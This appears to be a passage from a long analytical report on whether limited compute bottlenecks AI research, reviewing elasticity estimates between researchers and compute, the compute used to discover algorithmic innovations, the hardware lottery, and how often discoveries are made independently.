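Much of the data was rough. Staff numbers came from the financial database PitchBook and include people who do no research. Some of the wages came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts, and the rest came from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu based p on rental prices for the chips that each company was probably using. They had no measurements of E, so they divided Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three. They chose that ratio because the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

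The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, is 2.58. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value of σ, labor is a good substitute for compute, and a fixed supply of compute does not put a ceiling on progress.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. These are tests at a scale close to that of the largest current models, so each one needs more compute as models grow. The number of them is

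M = x·E/T

where T is training compute and x is the benefit of testing at smaller scale. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth the size of a full training run, x is 1,000. With M in place of E, the same data gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. With a σ of 0, extra researchers are useless unless the company can also run more experiments.

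### Why the same data gives opposite answers

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that wages stay constant, compute becomes ten times cheaper, training runs grow a thousandfold and staff grows fourfold. If research compute grows as fast as training runs, compute per researcher rises 250-fold after a tenfold fall in its price. This strong response implies a σ of about 2.4.

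But a near-frontier experiment now needs a thousand times as much computation and costs a hundred times as much. The company can run as many experiments as before, but only a quarter as many per researcher. A fourfold drop in experiments per researcher after a hundredfold rise in their price implies a σ of about 0.3.

In both calculations, the company spends a growing share of its budget on compute. This suggests that labor and compute are substitutes if the relevant price is that of a unit of computation, which has fallen, but complements if it is that of a near-frontier experiment, which has risen. The budget alone can't show which price is relevant.

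Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the version with raw compute. They argue that if it were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, which weakens the test because any error in that calculation could also have changed the estimate.

### Is research compute a fixed third of training compute?

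Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies spend a third as much on compute for everything other than final training runs as for the runs themselves, but later estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply a ratio of about nine. Part of this 27-fold difference is a matter of definition, since The Information's training figure may include work that Epoch counts as research. The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai implies ratios of about three and seven.

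An error of the same size in every year would change only the constant in the equation, not the estimate of 2.58. A drift over time in the true ratio of research compute to training compute would affect the estimate. For example, if computation became ten times cheaper relative to wages over the period while that ratio steadily fell ninefold, the correct σ would be about 1.6. With the same price change, the ratio would have to fall 38-fold to bring σ down to 1.

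The assumption is a bigger problem for the estimate based on near-frontier experiments. If E is always a third of T, then M changes only with x, which Whitfill and Wu also hold constant. Their regression compares company-years while holding T fixed, which holds E fixed too. The σ of −0.10 therefore means only that, for a given amount of training compute, staff numbers hardly varied with wages relative to chip prices. This is very weak evidence that experiments and labor are complements, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of E to T changed.

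Most of their other checks showed the same pattern. With DeepMind alone, which had the best wage data, the estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. With data from 2020 onward, they were 1.49 and −0.77. But when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although a σ below 1 makes the inputs complements. Such an adjustment is worth considering because if better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with half the compute, the experiment costs half as much even if chip prices stay the same. A σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at about 325-fold with equal weights, so compute would eventually limit progress, but only after large gains.

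*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) is more informative about γ than about σ. It estimated a production function for ideas in two computer vision tasks and found that it was notably more capital-intensive than traditional research. The paper treats this as good for growth, because research that relies on capital can speed up as investment grows. But that reliance is a handicap when chips are scarce, because a high γ lowers the ceiling on what extra labor can achieve. A high γ also suggests that the Douglas and Verstyuk figure of 0.2 for computing capital is low for deep learning.

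### The case that compute is a bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. This may be because better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms, some of which turn out to be more efficient. If so, software progress would be harder without more chips. The similar rates are only suggestive evidence of this, because they would also fit the simpler explanation that growing interest in computing attracted money to both.

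In a later post, Epoch AI used evidence from other industries. The economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing was 0.7. With equal weights, that value would limit AI research effort to five times its current level, however many AI researchers a company had. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by the same economists of 0.5 to 0.7 for the United States, which gives a limit of two to five times the current level. It also cautions that their figures are for traditional capital rather than AI.

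A shortage of compute can slow research a lot even if it puts no ceiling on research effort. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) considers the Cobb-Douglas case with a compute share of two-thirds, where ten times the labor with fixed compute raises research effort only 2.2-fold. The long-run return to adding labor alone is a third of r, so if r is 1, each doubling of labor would eventually produce only a third of a doubling of A.

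### Davidson's case that the bottleneck is weak

Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that estimates of how well labor can substitute for capital in ordinary industries are a poor guide to AI research. The ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold in the data behind those estimates. Applying them to a company that suddenly has thousands of times as much research labor means extrapolating far beyond anything economists have observed.

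Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, and Cobb-Douglas fits long-run economic growth well. Davidson borrows an explanation from Charles Jones, who suggested that firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. A factory with too many workers for its machines wastes some of their time this year, but in ten years it may have a different process. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganize research in days or weeks. That is possible, but they would have to discover which new methods work, and some of that would require experiments.

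Estimates from factories also don't measure the effect of smarter workers. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. If that is right, better researchers alone would exceed the fivefold ceiling implied by a σ of 0.7, with no extra chips. But this is weak evidence, because the eight were guessing about something none of them has seen.

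Davidson adds that AI companies can make progress in several ways and will favor those that need the least compute. They might learn from ever smaller experiments, improve their data or build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A washing machine factory has fewer such options. But these alternatives help only while they still offer large gains.

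Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, largely by working backward from the maximum speedup. He considers what researchers could do with unlimited intelligence and today's chips, judges a maximum speedup below tenfold implausible, and rejects the values of ρ that would imply one. Which values he rejects depends on his giving compute and labor equal weights. In the forum discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he defends the equal weights on the grounds that companies plainly want both more good researchers and more compute. But with a weight of two-thirds on compute, even a ρ of −0.2 would limit the speedup to less than tenfold.

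Interviews with AI researchers only partly support Davidson's view. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the researchers expected AI labor to get much more out of each experiment, but they also expected compute to be a bottleneck. They thought abundant AI labor might make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. If those figures are ceilings on the speedup, and compute and labor have equal weights, σ lies between 0.5 and 0.81, below Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1. The true ceilings could be higher, because the estimates were for abundant rather than unlimited labor.

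### Why hasn't research already hit a ceiling?

The history of deep learning is a better test than washing machines. A commenter in the same discussion points out that compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom. Research labor has grown by only three or four. The CES function treats the inputs symmetrically, so if they are strong complements, a shortage of labor should have made extra compute almost useless by now.

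If compute and labor had equal weights in 2012 and σ was 0.7, the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute would have fallen from 50% to below 2%. Companies that minimize cost would therefore spend less than 2% of their research budgets on compute. With a σ of 0.83, they would spend about 10%. In fact, AI companies spend most of their budgets on compute. This is strong evidence against a low σ between labor and raw compute, as Davidson accepted.

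It is much weaker evidence against a low σ between labor and near-frontier experiments. Training runs have also grown enormously, so a company must spend far more on compute to run the same number of these experiments. Davidson guesses that the number has fallen slightly over the past decade, while labor has grown perhaps a hundredfold, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With a σ of 0.7, a tenfold rise in labor per experiment would increase compute's share of the budget from 50% to 73%, which is close to the shares at MiniMax and Z.ai. The match is only suggestive because it depends on the starting share, but the version with near-frontier experiments at least correctly implies that compute's share rises.

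Davidson still doubts that these experiments are a serious bottleneck. He says the number run worldwide has dropped significantly because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. A commenter replies that an individual company could have kept up its own experiments by raising its budget. For example, a company that spends $100 million on a model can spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the full run. Growth in staff could also have made up for a fall in experiments, so steady progress does not show that experiments are unimportant.

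The same discussion contains a thought experiment that Davidson considers probably the best argument against the near-frontier version. In it, a company has OpenAI's chips, but its employees think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and its best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. This company would surely make much slower progress. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of faster and better researchers to run out at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff.

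The argument works against a σ near 0 but is weaker against moderate values. With a σ of 0.7 and equal weights, cutting labor to a tenth reduces research effort to about a quarter, while increasing labor tenfold raises it 2.4-fold. Because the benefits of extra labor shrink gradually, a moderate σ doesn't require a coincidence.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether researchers need experiments that grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unresolved and call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledged that experimental compute could be a strong complement to labor, but left it out of its model and deferred it to future work.

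### Experiments that could measure σ

A company could measure σ by giving its research teams random amounts of labor and compute and comparing their progress. Random assignment would remove a major weakness of the historical data, in which wages, chip prices, staff and training runs all changed together. Cunningham and colleagues recommend such trials but note that they would be expensive. As a much cheaper alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

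Suppose managers expect a 1.3-fold speedup from doubling researchers and a 1.4-fold speedup from doubling compute. Under the CES function, the inputs are complements if the managers expect doubling both to give more than a 1.82-fold speedup (1.3 × 1.4), and substitutes if they expect less.

Doubling an input reveals very little about the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling labor multiplies research effort by 1.38 when σ is 0.7, by 1.40 when σ is 0.83 and by 1.41 when σ is 1. No manager can guess that precisely, and even a randomized trial would need very many teams to detect the difference. A hundredfold increase in labor would multiply effort by 3.7, 6 or 10 for the same values of σ, which would be far easier to tell apart.

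No company can give a team a hundred times as many people, but it could add AI agents on that scale, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute for human labor in these trials. The results would need careful interpretation, because agents may stall for lack of ability rather than lack of compute, as in the apple-picking model. Giving some of the stalled teams more compute would help separate the two explanations. If their progress resumed, compute had probably been the bottleneck. The length of the trial also matters, because a month-long trial measures how well teams cope with a sudden change, while Davidson's argument is about what they could do after reorganizing their work.

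Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and counting the innovations they find. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can make many discoveries with little compute, so a shortage matters less. But a full test would require training a model at frontier scale, which very few organizations can afford.

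## How much compute does it take to discover a new algorithm?

The history of a discovery can often show whether it needed large experiments, which company budgets can't. Researchers may need compute to conceive an idea, if the idea comes from watching experiments, and they need it to prove that the idea works. Developers may also need it to benefit from the idea, if the savings are large only in big training runs.

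Discovering an algorithm can take far less compute than the training runs that later benefit from it. All the experiments published in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 operations in total, which eight modern H100 chips could repeat in a few hours. Developers now use the Transformer in training runs more than a million times as large.

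### The compute behind 36 innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) mainly measured the compute used to first show that an innovation works. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

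The compute used to discover each innovation ranges from a negligible amount, for nine of them, to 3.9 × 10^23 operations, for a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. Most of the nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to test them. Some still needed a lot of hardware. Testing one method of splitting a model across many chips briefly required the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

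For the other 27 innovations, the number of operations used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar improved only 1.3-fold a year, so spending per innovation must have almost doubled annually. Newer ideas may need larger tests, or researchers may have used more chips because they had them.

Barnett then counted how many innovations a cap on compute would have excluded. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have excluded about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

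A cap of 10^21 operations per innovation also excludes half of the catalog, but the excluded share has risen sharply over time. Nearly all of the older innovations fit under the cap, and none of the newest do.

| Year introduced | Innovations in the catalog | Number that used less than 10^21 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | 15 | 12 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The result for eight H100s doesn't cover 2024, because Barnett had no hardware figures for that year's innovations. At least six of those eight innovations came from DeepSeek or Meta, the developers of the two models. Both companies had large clusters and good reason to test a method at close to the size they planned to use, so the table may show how much compute they had rather than how much the ideas required.

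Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which are part of the compute needed to come up with an idea. Nobody has measured how much compute these failures use, but it would have to be very large to overturn the result. If every published success came with nine failures of the same size, the share of innovations under the 10^21 cap would fall only from 50% to 39%. Researchers under a cap would also use less compute by running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones sooner.

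The totals also leave out most of the later work that persuades a company to adopt a method. In 2022, researchers used 6.6 × 10^22 operations to introduce fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to fill in a gap in a text. Two years later, DeepSeek used even more, 8.6 × 10^22 operations, to check the method for itself.

### Innovations that pay off at large scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the most valuable innovations do need a lot of compute. This guest post for Epoch AI summarizes *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Josephson, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by a University of Chicago team. The team calls an innovation compute-independent if it helps small models and continues to help large ones, and compute-dependent if it does little for small models, or even harms them, but helps large ones a lot.

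| Innovation | What it does | Class | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Gives the model direct access to every earlier token | Dependent | 20- to 50-fold |
| Mixture-of-experts | Uses only part of the network for each token | Dependent | 7- to 11-fold |
| Sparse attention | Looks at only some of the earlier tokens | Dependent | 4.8- to 7-fold |
| Multi-query attention | Reduces the memory needed to generate text | Dependent | None |
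| Rotary embeddings | Encode the positions of tokens | Independent | 1.7-fold |
| Layer normalization | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | Independent | 1.7-fold |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data around the chip | Independent | None, but training runs 2 to 4 times as fast |

Multi-query attention shows why a small test can miss an algorithm's benefit. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became important when models grew large enough for memory to limit how fast they could generate text.

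Josephson estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in efficiency. But multiplying the savings in the table puts their share at 86% to 89% of the doublings, close to the share that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to two scale-dependent innovations.

But the classification measures the scale at which an idea helps developers, not the compute researchers need to find it. Sanderson and colleagues make this distinction and add that researchers may first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments. Josephson writes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, but the Transformer is a poor example of this. Sanderson's team estimated its compute saving from the original 2017 experiments, in which a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 operations outperformed an older model trained with 7.7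 × 10^19. A large gain was therefore visible at a very small scale, although some earlier research found that LSTMs were more efficient than Transformers in small models.

The team's own experiments are also weak evidence. They trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. With multi-query attention and sparse attention, the smaller model was less efficient and the larger one was still slightly below the baseline. Rotary embeddings, layer normalization and FlashAttention together cut the compute needed 3.5-fold in the smaller model, the figure Josephson quotes, but only 1.8-fold in the larger one. If anything, the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank with scale. Two sizes so close together can't show whether either trend continues.

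### Why a small test can mislead

Researchers usually try an idea on a small model first, because the test takes little compute and most ideas fail. If the idea helps, they repeat the test at several larger sizes and extend the trend to the size they plan to train. The table gives an invented example with two methods, assuming each trend continues. A method saves compute if its figure is above 1 and wastes compute if it is below 1.

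| Training compute (operations) | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10^20 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 10^22 | 1.04 | 1.43 |
| 10^24 | 0.87 | 2.04 |

A researcher who tests only at 10^18 operations picks method A over method B, which is the wrong choice for a large model. Testing at 10^20 as well reveals the trends, but A still looks better. The researcher has to trust the extrapolation or run a larger test.

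A gain measured on a small model can vanish at larger scale if the method supplies something that a large model learns by itself. This may be true of a recent record in the nanoGPT speedrun. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the training time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints based on short sequences of tokens, a sixfold gain from experiments that used very little compute. A large model already predicts common short sequences well, so the hints may help it much less, but only a test on a larger model could settle that.

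OpenAI faced this problem when it developed GPT-4.5. Alex Paino, who led the machine learning side of pretraining, discussed the work in a company video. According to a summary on the Japanese site Timewell, small experiments often gave promising results that disappeared or reversed at large scale. OpenAI therefore started large trial runs a year before the real one. It began with GPT-4's design, which it knew to be stable, and added changes one at a time to check that each still helped as the scale grew. Even so, the way different components scaled surprised the team, according to notes on the video in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*.

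Some ideas fail in early tests because the models are too weak to benefit. Yann Dubois of OpenAI gives the example of reinforcement learning, which researchers considered too finicky until scale made it work (interview, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, thetranscriptdesk). A laboratory that judged the idea by its early results would have dropped one of the main sources of recent progress.

If a decisive test requires a run one-thousandth the size of the final one, as in Whitfill and Wu's example, then larger frontier models require more compute for each test. Eight H100s working at 40% of their rated speed could finish the test for a final run of 10^24 operations in under four days. The same chips would need a year for a final run of 10^26 operations.

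Post-training research also takes compute, because researchers have to try each method on an existing model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute because post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much experimental compute.

### Can researchers avoid large tests?

Josephson partly accepts Davidson's argument that researchers can learn from ever smaller experiments, but argues that what counts as small has changed. A small experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains and far more than most independent researchers can afford.

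The growth rates in Barnett's catalog give Davidson some support. If a convincing test had to use a fixed fraction of the final run's compute, the compute behind each innovation should have grown as fast as training compute. It grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while training compute for notable models grew about fourfold. But the catalog mostly covers first demonstrations, and the compute companies use for final checks may have grown faster.

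Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a more recent case. Magic, which develops coding agents, lacked a giant cluster, so it concentrated on algorithmic efficiency. It trained models at four scales, from about 10^21 to 10^24 operations, and fitted a curve to their losses. Its recipe matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. A run ten times as large cost about $4 million and beat every open base model Magic compared it with.

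This is good evidence that a company can find and confirm large gains without frontier-scale experiments. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, because the most advanced companies don't publish their base models for comparison. Magic's largest run was also substantial, using about as much compute as Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028 if past growth continues.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as open. It notes that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and might learn to do it better, but that experiments using little compute may reveal little about what works in ever larger models. Better extrapolation would itself be a valuable discovery, since it would reduce the compute needed to show that each later algorithm works.

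### The hardware lottery

An idea can also fail because researchers have the wrong kind of hardware, however much they have. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had invented most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to change each parameter during training. But most researchers did not accept deep networks as promising until the 2010s. Ordinary processors handled instructions one after another and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory, which made them very bad at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. In the 2000s, researchers began to use graphics chips, which were designed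 for video games and animation and do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

In this history, researchers came up with the ideas using little compute but could not prove their value for decades. They could prove the Transformer's value sooner because it processes all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips.

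The hardware lottery complicates a production function that measures experimental compute only by quantity. More chips of the current kind make it easier to test ideas that suit those chips, but may do little for other ideas. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative computer vision design from 2017 that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialized chips that other neural networks use. When Hooker wrote, developing a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers design for methods that already have many users.

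Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, for example, might be worse than the alternatives on any chip. But if some good ideas have been neglected only for lack of suitable chips, a new kind of chip could cause a burst of progress that nobody would have predicted from the number of researchers or total compute.

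## Do researchers keep making the same discoveries independently, and what would that show?

Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out evolution by natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus. Sociologists call such cases multiples, and they call discoveries made by only one person or group singletons. If several groups find an idea at about the same time, no one discoverer was indispensable, and the cause is probably something they shared, such as earlier results, better computers or a common interest in the problem. Multiples would then support the view that AI progress comes from measurable inputs.

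In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) gave the best-known early evidence, a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton, who studied 264 multiples (discoveries made independently by more than one researcher), argued that all discoveries are multiples in principle and that singletons are the cases that need explaining. Many researchers drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it, so a singleton may be a discovery that others would also have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of Merton's examples, the scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that other people made again after he died.

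Merton's theory still allows for genius. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a genius as equivalent to many lesser scientists, who would together have made the same discoveries eventually. In the law of algorithmic progress, a genius would count as a large amount of research effort, R.

Merton also acknowledged that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Without that number, a list of multiples cannot show how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely, which a forecaster would need to know.

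### What chance alone would produce

In 1978 the psychologist Dean Simonton proposed that multiples are simply what chance produces when many people are searching. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have one chance in 1,000 of finding a certain idea this year. On average one of them will find it, but the actual number could be zero, one, two or more. The probability of exactly k discoverers follows the Poisson distribution,

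P(k) = e^(−μ)·μ^k/k!

where μ is the average number of discoverers per idea. Researchers then find a share 1 − e^(−μ) of all the available ideas. Among the ideas they find, the share of multiples is 1 − μ/(e^μ − 1).

| Average discoverers per idea (μ) | Ideas that someone finds | Multiples among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 23% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |
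| 4 | 98% | 93% |

If all ideas are equally easy to find and each is discovered once on average, it is common for an idea to be discovered more than once, yet 37% are never discovered. A long list of independent repeat discoveries therefore doesn't prove that discoveries are inevitable.

The model also connects multiples to λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to current research effort. Suppose a small cut in effort removes 1% of all discoveries at random. The field loses an idea only if the removed discovery was the only one of that idea, so the percentage of ideas lost is 1% times the share of singletons. If duplication is the only cause of diminishing returns, λ equals that share. With an average of 1, λ is 0.58, and doubling the effort raises the number of ideas found by only 37%. With an average of 2, λ falls to 0.31.

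This duplication is not necessarily wasteful. Merton warned that funders who try to eliminate it may reduce the chance that anyone solves an important problem. In the model, halving the average from 2 to 1 cuts that chance from 86% to 63%.

The share of multiples should also rise as a field grows, because each idea has more potential discoverers. But this holds only if news travels at the same speed as before, since a group that has read about an idea can no longer discover it independently. Suppose researchers in a field would independently make a given discovery once a year on average. If news of the first discovery takes a year to spread, there is a 63% chance that another group makes the same discovery before hearing of it. If researchers post their papers online and the news takes only a month, the chance falls to 8%. With ten times as many researchers and the same one-month delay, it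 rises to 57%. Machine learning has had both rapid growth and fast online publication, so the model does not clearly predict whether multiples should have become more common.

The assumption that all ideas are equally easy to find is probably wrong. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four datasets, including Merton's 264 multiples and Simonton's later collection of 1,434. In all four, more ideas had many discoverers than a Poisson distribution would produce. This would be expected if some problems attract far more attention than others.

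Multiples are an even worse guide to inevitability when researchers pay more attention to some ideas than others. Suppose half of all ideas have an average of 1.8 discoverers and the other half have 0.2, keeping the overall average at 1. Multiples now make up 55% of the ideas found, compared with 42% when attention is even, but researchers find only 51% of all ideas instead of 63%, and they miss 82% of the neglected half.

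### Were the machine learning cases independent?

Backpropagation is the most famous case of independent discovery in machine learning. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematical method in a 1970 thesis that had nothing to do with neural networks, and Paul Werbos developed a version in a 1974 thesis on prediction in the behavioral sciences. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described a version for neural networks in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in a 1986 paper in *Nature*, where they acknowledged that Parker and LeCun had found variants independently.

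The discoveries of the mid-1980s are good evidence that the field was ready. The 16 years between the first thesis and the *Nature* paper are harder to interpret. People in different fields could find the same method, but the people who most needed it could also miss it after it was published. Poor communication caused part of the delay, and suitable hardware for neural networks then took decades more to arrive.

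The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is a cleaner case. It is a neural network that learns to compress data into a few random variables and to generate new data from them. Training makes small adjustments to a calculation, but a random draw has nothing to adjust. VAEs solve this by writing the random variable as z = m + s·ε, where ε is noise from a fixed distribution. The network can then learn the average, m, and the spread, s, by ordinary backpropagation.

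Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published the variational autoencoder in December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra published essentially the same method four weeks later, in January 2014. Kingma and Welling later added a note to their paper saying that the other group had worked independently. Four weeks is also very little time to read a paper, develop the mathematics, run experiments and write up the results. Both groups tested the method on small images such as handwritten digits, so they did not need an unusual amount of compute. However, both drew on much of the same recent research on approximate statistical inference.

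Sequence-to-sequence models, in which one network reads a sentence and another writes its translation, look much less like an independent discovery. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom published an early version in October 2013. Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues followed in June 2014, and Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le in September 2014. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le cite both earlier papers and credit Kalchbrenner and Blunsom with being the first to turn a whole sentence into a single vector, or list of numbers. Some of the work may have started independently, since a project can begin before the papers it cites are published. But the published record fits a series of improvements on a known idea at least as well as it fits independent discovery.

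The most recent example is reinforcement learning for reasoning. In January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 within days of each other. Both companies had trained a language model to reason at length by rewarding correct final answers, without more complicated techniques such as a separate model that scores each step of the reasoning.

The two companies may not have known about each other's work, but they certainly knew that OpenAI had succeeded. Four months earlier, OpenAI had announced its o1 model, said that it used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and published a graph showing that performance rose with more of this training. Both Chinese papers compare their results with o1. A team that knows a goal is achievable has less reason to give up after a failed attempt, and it can ignore many alternatives.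 The case shows that skilled teams can quickly reproduce an advance from a rough description, but it is weak evidence that they would have made the advance at the same time without that description.

*Position* (2024), a paper in favor of publishing negative results in machine learning, gives another example, the image-recognition networks GoogLeNet and VGG. Two groups developed them independently and entered them in the same contest in 2014. Both networks were much deeper than earlier ones, but VGG repeated one simple layer design, whereas GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side. Whether the groups made the same discovery depends on whether the discovery was that deeper networks work better or how to build one.

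This problem of hindsight affects the older lists too. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) cites the historian Thomas Kuhn's objection to a standard example of multiple discovery, energy conservation. Kuhn argued that its supposed co-discoverers found different pieces, which later scientists combined into one theory.

Work can also look independent when ideas have leaked between groups. James Watson had seen one of Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's X-ray photographs before he and Francis Crick finished the double-helix model of DNA they published in 1953, yet Li and colleagues describe Franklin and Gosling as proposing the model independently. AI researchers often share ideas when they change employers or talk at conferences, and few of these exchanges leave a public record.

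### Has anyone counted multiples systematically?

Lists of discoveries made independently by several groups cannot show how common such discoveries are, because nobody compiles lists of discoveries made only once. The Transformer, for instance, has no well-known independent counterpart. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation model that also processed all the words of a text at once but used a different mechanism. Anyone counting independent discoveries would have to decide whether the two models were the same discovery.

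For science in general, *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Clancy, reviews several attempts to count more completely. The best count comes from structural biology, where scientists deposit almost every protein structure they find in a shared database, usually before publication. There, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer between 1999 and 2017. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy estimates from this that a typical project had about a 2.5% chance of being beaten to its result. The rate for American patents was at most about 0.02%.

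If duplication were this rare in AI research, it would hardly reduce λ. In the Poisson model, a 3% share of multiples gives a λ of 0.97. But the same share implies that researchers find only 6% of the available ideas, which is far from Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable.

Important ideas seem to have more discoverers. Papers on proteins with several independent discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other proteins. The most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an idea's discoverer gives up and the chance that someone else finds it is 2% to 3% a year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody does so within 20 years. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being found each year, that figure falls to 12%.

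Machine learning has no comparable count. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Huang (2026) made the closest attempt, an automated search of 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Huang looked for pairs of papers from the same year that later research used in similar ways. The search first found 483,809 pairs. Huang then removed pairs with a shared author, papers with fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers, and papers without a clear topic. Of the 162 pairs that remained, only four consisted of two papers on the same topic.

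Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, and suggests that online preprints are one reason. That explanation is plausible, because a group that sees a rival's preprint will usually cite it and do something different. But Huang's search is a poor way to measure how often simultaneous discovery happens. It covered only pairs of papers submitted to the same conference in the same year, which rules out most pairs. The final check also rejected any pair in which one paper cited the other, even though real co-discoverers often cite each other.

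The study presents only one same-topic pair as confirmed, and that pair is also unconvincing. One paper is about learning which measurements determine whether a robot can fit objects together, and the other introduces a benchmark for safe manipulation by robot hands. Both concern robots handling objects, but they don't appear to report the same discovery.

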